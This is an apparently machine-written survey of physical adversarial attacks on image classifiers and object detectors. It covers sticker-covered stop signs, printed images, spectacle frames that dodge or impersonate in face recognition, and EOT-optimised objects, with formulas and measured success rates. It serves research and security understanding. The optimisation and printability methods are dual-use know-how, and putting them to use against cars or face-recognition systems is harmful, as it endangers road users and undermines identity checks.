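# Physical adversarial examples: from altered images to stop signs, 3D-printed objects, patches and clothing

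## What makes an adversarial example physical

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns images, and in the earliest studies the alteration existed only in an image file. A physical adversarial example is a real object, print or garment that causes the wrong output when a camera or other sensor records it, such as a stop sign with stickers that make recognition software label it as a speed limit sign. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand or interfere with the lens.

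The difference matters for security because an attacker must break into a car's computer to alter the pixels inside it, but only has to reach a road sign to alter the sign. The physical attacker has less control over the result, however, since printing, weather, the camera lens or any of several layers of software can stop the pattern from changing what a product does. How serious a reported attack is therefore depends a good deal on how many of these obstacles the test included.

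### Classifiers, detectors and altered image files

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector finds objects in a scene and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that this distinction matters because hardly any application needs a road-sign classifier by itself. A car's camera records whole streets, so the software has to find the sign first.

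A detector's scoring method determines what an attacker has to achieve. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the widely used YOLO family of detectors, describes a network that divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box's score for "stop sign" is in principle the product of three numbers: the probability that the cell contains an object, the probability that the object is a stop sign, and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). For example, invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of about 0.68. The detector then discards every box that scores below some threshold. An attacker can therefore hide the sign without changing its label, by lowering the score of every box that covers it below the threshold.

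The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss for label l (a number that is large when the output is far from that label). Changes found by this method were far more effective than random noise. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable to people, the classifier was still right 51% of the time, but changes about a sixteenth as strong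 found by this method reduced its accuracy to zero. The altered digits also misled networks that had not been used to find the changes, with error rates from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair of models.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

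The symbol x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image. θ is the model's parameters, which stay fixed, and y is the correct label. J is the loss, which is high when the model's output doesn't match y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that rate, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

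An invented model with three input pixels shows how the formula works. It computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 and classifies the picture as a stop sign when the score is positive. A picture of a stop sign with pixel values (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 57%, so the model classifies it correctly. Brightening the outer two pixels would raise the score, and brightening the middle one would lower it. Since the loss rises when the score falls, the signs of the gradient are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the new picture is (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the probability of "stop sign" drops to 43%. For a model this simple, the formula finds the most damaging change within the limit set by ε. For a deep network it is an approximation, because it treats the loss as linear near x.

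Changing the three pixels shifted the score by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation on this sum. If a model has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, the shift is ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With that many inputs and the toy model's average weight, an ε of two millionths would produce the same shift of 0.6. Real models with that many inputs usually have much smaller weights, so the effect is less extreme. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so they mostly cancel.

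This arithmetic assumes that the tiny changes reach the classifier intact. In the best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. The ε used was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and printing and photographing the image can easily erase a change that small.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the formula. The targeted version replaces the correct label with the desired one and subtracts the step instead of adding it. An untargeted success can be trivial. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out that in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,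 an untargeted attack may only cause one breed of sled dog to be mistaken for another.

Attacks on detectors usually have different goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) also tried both. The appearing attack needs an extra condition, because an ordinary stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts a pattern only if human viewers neither mistake it for the real sign nor find it out of place. In its user study, 68% of participants recognised a stop sign in an earlier attack's image that contained the word STOP, so that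 image failed the condition.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the designer fully knows the target model and can compute the gradient directly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues defended this assumption for cars, arguing that an attacker might closely approximate the model by reverse engineering and that anyone building defences should prepare for a strong opponent. In a transfer attack, the designer works on one model, the surrogate, and uses the result on another whose workings are unknown. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack on a car's sign recognition without access to the model. Some systems, such as commercial face-recognition services, return results for outside queries, so an attacker can adjust a pattern by trial and error.

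White-box results give little information about how well a pattern transfers to other models. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, there was still no paper that had conclusively demonstrated transfer between object detectors or measured how reliable it was.

### From the object to the decision

The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the physical case as x′ = x + R(M(δ), c), where δ is the pattern as designed on the computer, M is the manufacturing step, R is what the sensor records of the manufactured object, and c is the conditions at that moment, such as light, weather and distance. A digital attack has neither M nor R. The survey also drops the strict limit on how much each pixel can change and requires only that the result not look suspicious to people, because the sensor may not record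 a pattern too faint for people to see.

Manufacturing is the first stage that can weaken an adversarial pattern, because printers blur fine detail and cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt and colleagues added a penalty for unprintable colours to their optimisation, a method they took from Sharif and colleagues, who had printed patterns on spectacle frames. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) calls printing distortion the major obstacle. In its tests, when faint patterns were computed without regard to printing, the classifier labelled the photographed printouts correctly. However, Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found that a large share of such patterns survived their printer and phone camera.

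Once an object is in the physical world, the lighting and viewpoint keep changing. A sign filmed from an approaching car grows from a few pixels to a few hundred, and the viewing angle shifts. Eykholt and colleagues add that nobody controls the background behind a road sign, a restriction that digital attackers can ignore. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard answer, expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the designer optimises the pattern for its average effect over many random viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. EOT helps only as far as the simulated variations resemble the real ones, so Eykholt and colleagues also included photographs of actual signs.

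The lens and sensor come next, and a cheap or distant camera may not record a subtle pattern at all. An attacker can also target the camera itself, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) did by putting a dotted sticker on it and leaving the objects unchanged. Wei and colleagues note that such a sticker must disturb the image enough to mislead the model, but not so much that someone notices a fault in the camera.

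Cropping and resizing were at the centre of an early dispute. Tests on sign classifiers had cut the sign out of each frame and scaled it to a fixed size. Lu and colleagues argued that a close crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which made it easier for the pattern to work in these tests than on a road. A detector places its boxes inaccurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage at varying shifts and scales, and the detector also uses pixels outside the box. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues saw no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reported such patterns the following year, so that claim is out of date, but the reasons detectors are harder to fool still hold.

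An attack can still fail once the image reaches the model. A pattern designed on a surrogate model may not fool the real target. Training the target on adversarial examples can also make an attack less effective. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both clean and adversarial examples, its error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on the ones it still misclassified was 81.4%.

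In a vehicle, later stages process the model's output for each frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) traces that output through these stages. A tracker links detections across frames and can keep track of an object through short gaps, so an attack that hides the object only in scattered frames may have no effect. Some cars also use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. Retaining detections in these ways helps an attack that makes a nonexistent object appear, because it may need to fool the model only briefly.

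In the last stage, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller applies the brakes. If the tracker has picked up the stop sign before the car reaches its minimum braking distance, the car may still halt in time despite later misses. An attack can therefore succeed at the model level (the perception model gives a wrong output) without succeeding at the system level (the whole vehicle displays or does the wrong thing).

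### One attack, several success rates

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack works, but authors count different cases. In a hypothetical test, a camera approaches a stop sign ten times, recording 100 video frames each time. The sign carries a pattern meant to hide it from a detector. The detector misses the sign in all 100 frames of one approach, in 80 frames of each of eight others, and in 40 frames of the last.

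| What the experimenter counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector misses the sign | 780 of 1,000 | 78% |
| Trials, with success defined as a miss in most frames | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Whole approaches in which the detector never finds the sign | 1 of 10 | 10% |

If the pattern were instead an appearing attack that made a false sign appear in exactly these frames, and the car needed only one frame to register it, the attack would succeed in 100% of approaches. Real systems may need more than one frame, which would change both figures. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a frame-by-frame rate of 50% corresponds to 0% for hiding and 100% for appearing.

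The baseline matters just as much, because an attack's success rate means little without the miss rate for the unaltered object. In the 2023 driving study, a stop-sign attack on the detector YOLO v2 had an average success rate of 71.2% over nine distance bands up to 45 metres. But the detector never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Averaging the study's figures for that sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack accounts for roughly five percentage points.

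### The main demonstrations and the kinds of test

The years below are those of first publication. Nearly all the target models date from before 2025, and finding out whether a pattern works on a current model would need a new test.

| Year | Object | Target system | Kind of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Image files | Image classifiers | Digital | Szegedy and colleagues |
| 2014 | Image files | Image classifiers | Digital, single-step method | Goodfellow and colleagues |
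| 2016 | Printed photographs | Inception v3 classifier | Printouts photographed with a phone | Kurakin and colleagues |
| 2016 | Spectacle frames | Face recognition | Photographs in stable conditions | Sharif and colleagues, described by Eykholt and colleagues |
| 2017 | 3D-printed objects | Image classifiers | Real objects from many viewpoints | *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* |
| 2017 | Stop signs with posters or stickers | Road-sign classifiers | Laboratory photographs and drive-by video | Eykholt and colleagues |
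| 2018 | Stop-sign posters and stickers | Object detectors | Scenes at varying distance and angle | *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* |
| 2018 | Hiding and appearing patterns for stop signs | Object detectors | Indoors, outdoors and on roads | *Seeing isn't Believing* |
| 2019 | Sticker on the camera | Image classifier | Real camera | *Adversarial camera stickers* |
| 2019 | Speed-limit signs | Sign recognition in a commercial car | Real driving | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* |
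| 2019 | Patterns worn by people | Several person detectors | Digital and physical, with transfer | *Making an Invisibility Cloak* |
| 2020 | Light projected onto faces | Face recognition | Physical projection | Nguyen and colleagues, described by Wei and colleagues |
| 2023 | Stop signs with patches | Detection, tracking, planning and control | Filmed signs, then simulated driving | Wang and colleagues |
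| 2024 | Stop and speed-limit signs with patches | Four vehicle models on sale | Transfer attacks on real cars | Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Printouts with barely visible changes | Image classifier | Printouts photographed with a phone | *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* |
| 2025 | Sign-like images from a text-to-image model | Traffic-sign recognition | Appearing attack, with a survey of viewers | *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* |

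Photographing a printout tests the pattern with a real printer and camera, but usually with the page flat and facing the lens. Turning an object in front of the camera, or photographing a sign from set distances and angles, adds changes in viewpoint. Drive-by video adds motion and the steady growth of the sign in the frame. If the experimenters then crop the sign out by hand, they are testing only a classifier. Only running a detector on the full frames shows whether the pattern still works when the model has to locate the object itself.

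Another limit of recorded video is that the model's outputs cannot change the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control a real or simulated vehicle and so affect what the camera records next. The test therefore also involves tracking, planning and braking. Wang and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 by feeding detection rates measured on filmed signs into a simulator.

Tests on commercial products include parts that outsiders cannot copy, especially the manufacturer's own model and any memory the software keeps. These tests are also slow and reveal little about what happens inside the product. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues drove borrowed and rented cars at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They made three runs for each combination of car, sign and attack, and judged success by what the car displayed to its driver.

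## The first tests: printed images and spectacle frames

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether an altered image still misleads a classifier after someone prints and photographs it. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with full knowledge of the model. They printed original and altered pictures on the same sheets and photographed the sheets with a phone, pointing it roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light without precisely controlling the distance or angle. Markers in the corners let software straighten each photograph and cut the pictures out at their original size. Each run used 102 images, minus the 3% to 6% typically lost because the software couldn't find the markers in a photograph.

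### Three ways to alter an image

Pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 255, and ε is the most that any value may change. Kurakin and colleagues used values of ε up to 16, a change that people see as slight noise, if they notice it at all. That is still about nine times the change in the panda example.

Their "fast" method is the single-step formula of Goodfellow and colleagues. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps of size α instead, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

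X₀ = X, Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(Xₙ, y))}

X is the original image and Xₙ is the image after n steps. "Clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255. Recomputing the gradient at each step helps because the gradient at the original image is reliable only near that image.

The third method, "iterative least-likely class", is a targeted attack. It picks the label that the model considers least probable for the picture, y_LL, and moves towards it:

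Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(Xₙ, y_LL))}

The least likely label usually has little to do with the picture, so the classifier may label a dog an aeroplane. Targeting that label was the most damaging of the three methods on image files at ε = 16. The fast method roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at ε = 2, but increasing ε had little further effect until it passed 32.

### What printing and photographing undid

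To measure how many attacks the printer and camera spoil, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

d = Σₖ C(Xᵏ) · [1 − C(X′ᵏ)] · C(T(X′ᵏ)) / Σₖ C(Xᵏ) · [1 − C(X′ᵏ)]

Here Xᵏ is the k-th original image, X′ᵏ is its altered version, and T is the transformation under study, such as printing and photographing. C is 1 when the classifier gives the correct label and 0 when it does not. The bottom sum counts the images for which the classifier gets the original right and the altered file wrong. The top sum counts how many of those altered images it gets right after the transformation. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 originals correctly, which excludes the other 20 from both sums, and the alteration makes it misread 60 of the 80. If it reads 15 of those 60 correctly from the photographs, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

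The table below shows the results at ε = 16 for randomly chosen images, which Kurakin and colleagues call the average case. Every column except the last gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Method | Clean files | Altered files | Clean photos | Altered photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
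| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The clean columns differ between rows because each run used its own random images. With about a hundred images per run, gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between the fast and least-likely-class methods is much larger. On files, the least-likely-class method lowered the classifier's accuracy by 78 percentage points and the fast method by 49. On photographs, the fast method still lowered accuracy by 43 points (79.8 minus 36.4), while the least-likely-class method lowered it by only 11.

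Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker using the fast method at this strength could expect the classifier to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. That error rate is correct, but the classifier also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs in the same run, so the increase of 43 percentage points better measures the attack's effect.

Photographing the images altered by the fast method changed some of the classifier's answers, although its overall accuracy was nearly the same on files and photographs. A destruction rate of 12.5% means that the classifier was right on the photographs of about six of the roughly fifty images on which the attack had worked. It must have been right on the file and wrong on the photograph for about as many other altered images.

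Fainter patterns lost more of their effect when printed and photographed. At ε = 2, the destruction rate for the fast method rose to 61.1%. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class method had almost no effect after printing, with 75.8% accuracy on photographs of altered images and 76.8% on photographs of clean ones.

These figures are based only on the classifier's top guess. Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often the correct label was missing from its top five guesses, which is harder for an attacker to achieve. The fast method at ε = 16 achieved this in about a third of the photographs, and its destruction rate by this measure was 40%.

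### Why the strongest digital attack was the weakest in print

An attacker with a copy of the model can test many images on a computer and print only the most promising, instead of using random ones. Kurakin and colleagues imitated this in their "prefiltered case." They chose 102 images that the classifier labeled correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, with at least 80% confidence each time.

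The selection lowered the destruction rate for the fast method at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%. But it raised the rate for the two iterative methods, from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. So the model's high confidence in a wrong answer on the file did not reliably predict that the attack would survive being photographed.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods reach their high confidence through subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the camera then disturbs. The iterative patterns are also visibly finer than those of the fast method, and they don't always use the full change that ε allows. Blur can erase fine patterns. If a pattern brightens one pixel by 16 and darkens its neighbour by 16, a lens that blurs the two together records their average, and the change disappears. If the pattern brightens both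 by 16, the average still rises by 16.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues applied simple changes to 1,000 images by computer, one kind at a time. Adjusting brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. These adjustments largely preserve the relation between neighbouring pixels. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression (which discards fine detail) disturb that relation, and could destroy as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative methods' examples. The fast method's examples again survived best, and no transformation undid every attack.

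None of the three methods accounted for the printer or camera, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded the success rates as a lower bound for an attack that did. They also showed several printouts to a phone app that used a different classifier. The app mislabelled them, but the researchers did not measure a success rate. The photographs covered a narrow range of conditions. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) remark in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the printouts seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

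The mismatch between files and prints has also turned up on networks newer than Inception v3, which is now a decade old. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned altered pictures of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. Four research models, none used in elections, classified each bubble as blank or filled. With the same limit of 16 levels per pixel, an iterative attack reduced two convolutional networks to 0% accuracy on the files. Both networks labelled every scan correctly after another network had removed scanning noise. Printing gave almost no protection to a transformer, a more recent type of network, which scored 50% on the files and 54% on the scans.

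The attacks that did best on files were again not the ones that did best on paper. In print, the most effective attack against three of the four models limits the sum of all pixel changes, which lets it change a few pixels strongly. Kamal and colleagues also measured how faithfully the printer reproduced each pattern, and found that fidelity did not predict success. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between files and prints for attackers who can only send queries to the ballot models.

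### Spectacle frames against face recognition

Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel of a picture slightly. Also in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, confined their changes to spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, but didn't limit how much they could change that area. They printed coloured patterns for the front of the frames and wore the frames in front of a camera.

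In their own measurements, changing the whole face in an image file by an average of 1.7 levels per pixel was enough to mislead a face-recognition network every time, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. An attack that depends on differences of one or two levels is therefore unlikely to work in print. The comparison isn't decisive, since some of Kurakin and colleagues' examples survived printing with changes of at most 16 levels.

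To design a pair of frames, Sharif and colleagues minimised a sum of three terms:

Σ_{x∈X} loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The pattern on the frames is r, X is a set of photographs of the wearer, f is the network, and t is the person the wearer wants to impersonate. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. Summing over many photographs forces the optimisation to find a single pattern that works for slightly different poses and expressions. The program also shifted and rotated the frames a little at every step, because real glasses move on the nose. For evasion, which Sharif and colleagues call dodging, the network only has to mistake the wearer for someone else, so the program raises the loss for the wearer's own identity.

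The second term is the total variation:

TV(r) = Σᵢⱼ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

It compares each pixel with the neighbour below and the neighbour to the right. A pixel that matches both adds nothing to the sum, while one that differs from them by 0.4 and 0.3 adds √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. Minimising the sum favours smooth patches of colour, which a camera records more reliably than sharp jumps between adjacent pixels. Smooth patches also look more like an ordinary design.

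The last term is the non-printability score. For one pixel of colour p̂ it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

where P is a set of colours that the printer can produce, and the score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. The score multiplies the distances between the wanted colour and each printable one, so a single close match is enough to bring it near zero. With only two printable colours, at distances of 0.5 and 0.4, a pixel would score 0.2. If it matched either colour exactly, it would score 0.

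Sharif and colleagues obtained P by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They also recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, and corrected for the difference. Their account contradicts *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), which describes the 2016 score as based on a fixed palette and not on a measurement of the printer.

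Later measurements confirm that printers alter these patterns. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average, though this figure does not measure how large the differences were. Restricting the colours in advance may not always help the attacker. Shrestha and colleagues designed pairs of patches for vehicle roofs seen from the air, with one patch in each pair limited to the measured colours of a particular printer. In simulation, that limit strengthened the attack on three of six models that label every pixel of a scene, and weakened it on two of four object detectors. When they photographed printed decals, they detected no effect, but the test could not rule out a success rate as high as the 12% in their simulation.

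#### Results for three wearers

The wearers were three of the paper's four authors. Sharif and colleagues built two networks on an existing face-recognition network and trained them to recognise the wearers, one among 10 people and the other among 143. The three stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The rates below are shares of the 30 to 50 photographs taken in each session.

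| Network | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation above the confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C, larger frames | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts a match only when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, as a real access system might. Sharif and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90, at which the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine matches. At these thresholds, two of the six impersonations never worked and two always did. The targets were random, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that some faces are hard for a given person to imitate.

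Evasion was easier, although wearer C evaded the 10-person network in 80% of photographs only with frames that covered 10% of the image. With the standard frames, he didn't evade it in any photograph. He was the only person wearing glasses in its training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues think the network had come to associate glasses with him.

Both networks recognised all three people in every ordinary photograph, but they weren't wearing the test frames in those photographs, so the evasion rates include any errors that plain frames of the same size would have caused. This may matter, because Sharif and colleagues mention that randomly coloured glasses were enough to evade the commercial service Face++ in several images. It is less of a concern for the impersonation results, since plain frames are unlikely to make someone look like one particular stranger.

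Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++ digitally and did not print the glasses. They adjusted the glasses using only the service's top three matches and their confidence scores. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair of faces.

In a 2019 follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, a neural network generated these frames, and the designs no longer depended on one attacker's face. In 2021, *FACESEC* compared attacks on five face-recognition systems and found that an attacker without access to the model gains much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data.

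### Stop signs at two distances

In both 2016 experiments, the distance between camera and pattern stayed nearly constant. A camera in a car approaching a stop sign records it from many distances, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would make the attacks then known fail. They altered photographs of stop signs with the fast method, the basic iterative method and the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. To give the attacker an advantage, they allowed changes of up to 51 levels in the fast method, about three times Kurakin and colleagues' maximum.

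The main target was a YOLO detector. Lu and colleagues printed 100 cropped signs in four versions on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, where the small prints look about as large as real signs a few metres away. The table gives the share of prints in which the detector found a stop sign.

| Version of the sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
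| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' search | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of them made a difference, and the destruction rate for the iterative method rose from 32% to 86%. Lu and colleagues conclude that distance corrupts the pattern.

The baseline weakens that conclusion, because the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. An attack could therefore show an effect on only 28 signs, and a destruction rate of 86% corresponds to 24 of them. Even in the original street photographs, the detector found only 30% of the signs, since many were far away.

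Lu and colleagues also attacked a sign classifier, using 30 more photographs, and this attack didn't always weaken with distance. The fast method cut the recognition rate to 70% of normal at 0.5 metres, but to 23% at 1.5 metres. The patterns computed for the classifier were coarser, which probably made them easier to record from farther away. Lu and colleagues therefore describe each pattern as most effective at a particular distance.

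They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one approach it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They don't report how many frames or approaches they tested. In the laboratory, the detector labelled one altered sign a "toilet" from about 20 centimetres away, but only from a certain angle.

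Lu and colleagues inferred from this that a majority vote over recent frames could protect a car, because the sign would be recognised correctly from most positions. They did not test this, and in their photographs the detector found even unaltered signs at 1.5 metres less than half the time.

The experiments can't fully support the title's claim. All three methods compute a pattern for one fixed picture, without optimizing it to work at other distances or angles. Their failure shows that a pattern made for one view often doesn't work from others, but leaves open whether someone could design a pattern for many views at once, a question Lu and colleagues raise themselves. They also concede that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it pushed all of the network's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates and other values unrelated to stop signs.

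Within about a week, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) gave part of the answer. It confirmed that the standard examples were fragile. When an altered picture of a cat was enlarged by a factor of just 1.002, Inception v3 recognised the cat again. But when Athalye optimised the alteration over random sizes, rotations and shifts, it kept working under all of them. This was still a digital test on a classifier. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* developed this idea into EOT and applied it to solid objects.

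Lu and colleagues published a second sceptical paper in October 2017. By December, three of its four authors had produced counterexamples. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns, some of them on physical objects, that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but the patterns had to change the image a great deal.

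## 3D-printed objects and stick-on patches

Lu and colleagues had tested patterns computed for one fixed picture, which usually failed when the viewing distance changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues instead computed a single pattern for many views. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), led to the first 3D-printed adversarial objects. By the end of 2017, researchers at Google had used a version of EOT to design a patch that changes the label a classifier gives to almost any picture containing it.

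### Optimising for many views at once

For an original picture x, an altered picture x′ and a target label y_t, the usual targeted attack is:

maximise log P(y_t | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ < ε, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

P(y_t | x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen label, and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the size of the change. In a physical attack, the classifier receives t(x′) instead of x′, where t is a transformation such as a rotation, a shadow or noise in the sensor. EOT therefore works with a distribution T of such transformations and maximises an average over it:

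maximise E_{t∼T}[log P(y_t | t(x′))] subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

E_{t∼T} means the average over transformations t drawn from T, and d measures how different two pictures look. The limit on visibility is now also an average, and it applies to the pictures that reach the classifier.

An invented example with two viewpoints shows the effect of averaging. A pattern has two coloured cells, and the changes to them, p and q, must stay between −1 and 1. From the front, the score for the target label is 4p − 2q. From the side, the cells appear in different parts of the picture, so the score is −2p + 4q. The logistic function turns each score into a probability.

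| Pattern | Probability of target, front | Probability of target, side | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the front view: p = 1, q = −1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | −3.00 |
| Compromise: p = 1, q = 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% | −0.13 |

The first pattern is the better choice if the camera will always be in front. The second is far better on average across both views, although it is not the best pattern for either view alone. The logarithm increases the second pattern's advantage because logarithms fall steeply as a probability nears zero, so high confidence in other views can't make up for one view in which the pattern fails badly.

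Athalye and colleagues replaced the strict limit on visibility with a penalty:

maximise E_{t∼T}[log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

LAB represents colours as numbers so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The weight λ determines how much visible change the optimisation allows for a gain in probability, and a large λ keeps the pattern faint.

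Nobody can compute the average over all of T exactly, since it contains infinitely many transformations. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, explains, so a random sample gives a usable estimate:

∇E_{t∼T}[log P(y_t | t(x′))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ log P(y_t | tᵢ(x′))

At each step the program draws n new transformations, computes the gradient through each of them, and moves x′ a little in the average direction. In the two-cell example, if the program has reached the pattern that is best for the front, the front view contributes almost nothing to the average gradient because its probability is already close to 100%. The side view contributes nearly all of it, so the next step lowers the front score somewhat to raise the side score.

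#### From a flat picture to a solid object

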